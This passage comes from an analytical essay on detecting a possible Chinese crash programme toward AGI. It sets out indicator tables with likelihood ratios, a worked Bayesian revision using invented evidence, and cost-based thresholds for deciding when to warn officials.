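The researchers reported one success and one failure. A 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects had dropped Xiamen University from its list, but in 2021 their searches found a new AI institute there, links with four big technology companies and many papers on AGI. They admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme. In Wuhan, they overlooked a growing centre of AI research until 2021. One Wuhan university school had published the second-highest number of AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, and a brain-mapping project in the city had won a grant of more than $10 million, which the researchers had set aside as an outlier. They had some of the right data in both cases, but for Wuhan they had not decided beforehand how large an anomaly had to be before somebody looked into it.

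ChinaTalk's two signs of a change of course, centralised resources and a new tone in public statements, are better chosen, because a government that put adoption first would be much less likely to show both. They also need thresholds. The industry ministry's AGI projects that ChinaTalk discussed aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips, so an order to assemble 100,000 would clearly count as centralisation, but an order for 5,000 might not. CNAS has urged Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

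The table below applies these lessons to the question of whether Beijing has begun a crash programme. The probabilities are rough judgements made in December 2026. The last two columns give the likelihood ratio if analysts see the event by the deadline and if they don't.

| Deadline | Event | Chance with a programme | Chance without | Ratio if seen | Ratio if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The premier's annual work report makes AGI a goal | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
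| June 2027 | Beijing orders cloud companies to give chips to one AI project | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
| December 2027 | Satellite images show a Chinese AI campus of a gigawatt or more | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| December 2027 | Leading researchers at three rival labs stop publishing within six months of one another | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
| December 2027 | Leading labs are still publishing the weights of their best models | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 2 |

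The giant campus has a ratio of only 2 because Alibaba or another company might build one for its customers. The work report is unlikely to name AGI even if a programme exists, since a government that was racing might prefer not to announce it.

If none of the first four events happened and the labs went on publishing, multiplying the ratios would lower a 14% estimate to about 1%, which is too low because a government that hid one of these events would probably hide others too.

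Writing the ratios down early stops analysts from deciding later that they had expected whatever happened. An analyst who has written that a mention of AGI in the work report would raise the estimate cannot also raise it because the report leaves AGI out. If analysts publish their list of indicators, Chinese officials could read it and avoid the events on it. Analysts could therefore keep a few indicators private and leave a dated copy of them with someone they trust.

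### A full revision

Suppose that in early 2027 an analyst puts the odds of a crash programme at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Over the next few months the analyst learns three things, all invented for this example. A ministry notice tells state-owned data centres to reserve capacity for AGI research, which is twice as likely if there is a programme as if there is not. An American newspaper reports that Beijing is pooling its chips, and the analyst considers this report 1.5 times as likely if there is a programme. A leading Chinese lab then publishes the weights of its best model, which is half as likely if there is a programme.

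| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Ministry notice | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Newspaper report | 1.5 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Published weights | 0.5 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |

The order in which the evidence arrives does not change the final estimate, but it can affect how the analyst feels about it. An analyst who learned of the published weights last might think the danger had passed, although the estimate is still higher than at the start.

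Now suppose the newspaper's reporter had only read the ministry notice. Once the notice existed, the story would have been just as likely to appear with or without a programme, so its ratio is 1 instead of 1.5. The odds go from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 9 and back to 1 to 9, which leaves the probability at 10%. If the reporter had also spoken to one official with some knowledge of his own, the ratio might be 1.2 and the probability 12%.

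For each new item, the analyst must therefore ask how likely it would be given everything already counted. People find this hard. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier experiment in which users of Heuer's technique rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The method based on Bayes's theorem did not handle correlated evidence well either. Tracing each report to its original source before assigning any numbers is slow, but it is probably the best protection against double-counting.

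The same three ratios, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, would take an analyst who began at 5% to about 7%, and one who began at 20% to about 27%. To report the full revision honestly, an analyst might therefore call a crash programme very unlikely, at about 14%, and add separately that reasonable starting points give anything from 7% to 27%. A single strong indicator would matter more than this disagreement over starting points. If leading researchers at three rival labs then went quiet, and that evidence had a ratio of 8, the analyst at 14% should move to 57%.

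### When to warn

A probability doesn't tell an analyst whether to raise the alarm. That depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Call the probability of a race *p*, the cost of missing it *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Warning is better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as saying:

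*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a race would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 1 divided by 10, or 10%. The analyst who reached 14% in the example should warn. The analyst who noticed that the newspaper had copied the notice is at exactly 10%, so warning and not warning have the same expected harm. If missing a race would be only four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and neither analyst should warn.

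A false alarm about a race to AGI could do great harm if it led American labs to skip safety tests or provoked a real Chinese programme. The harm depends on how officials respond, so each possible response needs its own threshold for acting. The ratios of harm below are only illustrations.

| Response | Cost of a missed race compared with a false alarm | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Buy more satellite images and hire translators | 99 times | 1% |
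| Warn officials privately | 9 times | 10% |
| Tighten chip controls | 3 times | 25% |
| Start an American crash programme | Half | 67% |

An estimate of 14% would justify the private warning and the extra satellite images, but none of the responses further down the table. People who argue that the United States should race if there is even a small chance of China racing are using the threshold for a cheap response to justify an extremely expensive one.

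The formula assumes that a warning prevents all the harm of a missed race. If a warning would prevent only half of that harm, its benefit halves and a threshold of 10% rises to about 18%. The benefit is smaller still if nobody can act on the warning.

Analysts should also keep the consequences of being wrong out of the probability. If an analyst raises an estimate from 14% to 40% to make sure that officials pay attention, and the officials then apply their own low threshold for acting, the analyst and the officials together have counted the harm of missing a race twice.

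An analyst who warns of events with an estimated probability of 14% will be wrong about six times out of seven, even if the estimates are accurate. Officials need to know this before the first warning. If they expect every warning to be right, they may stop listening after two or three false alarms.
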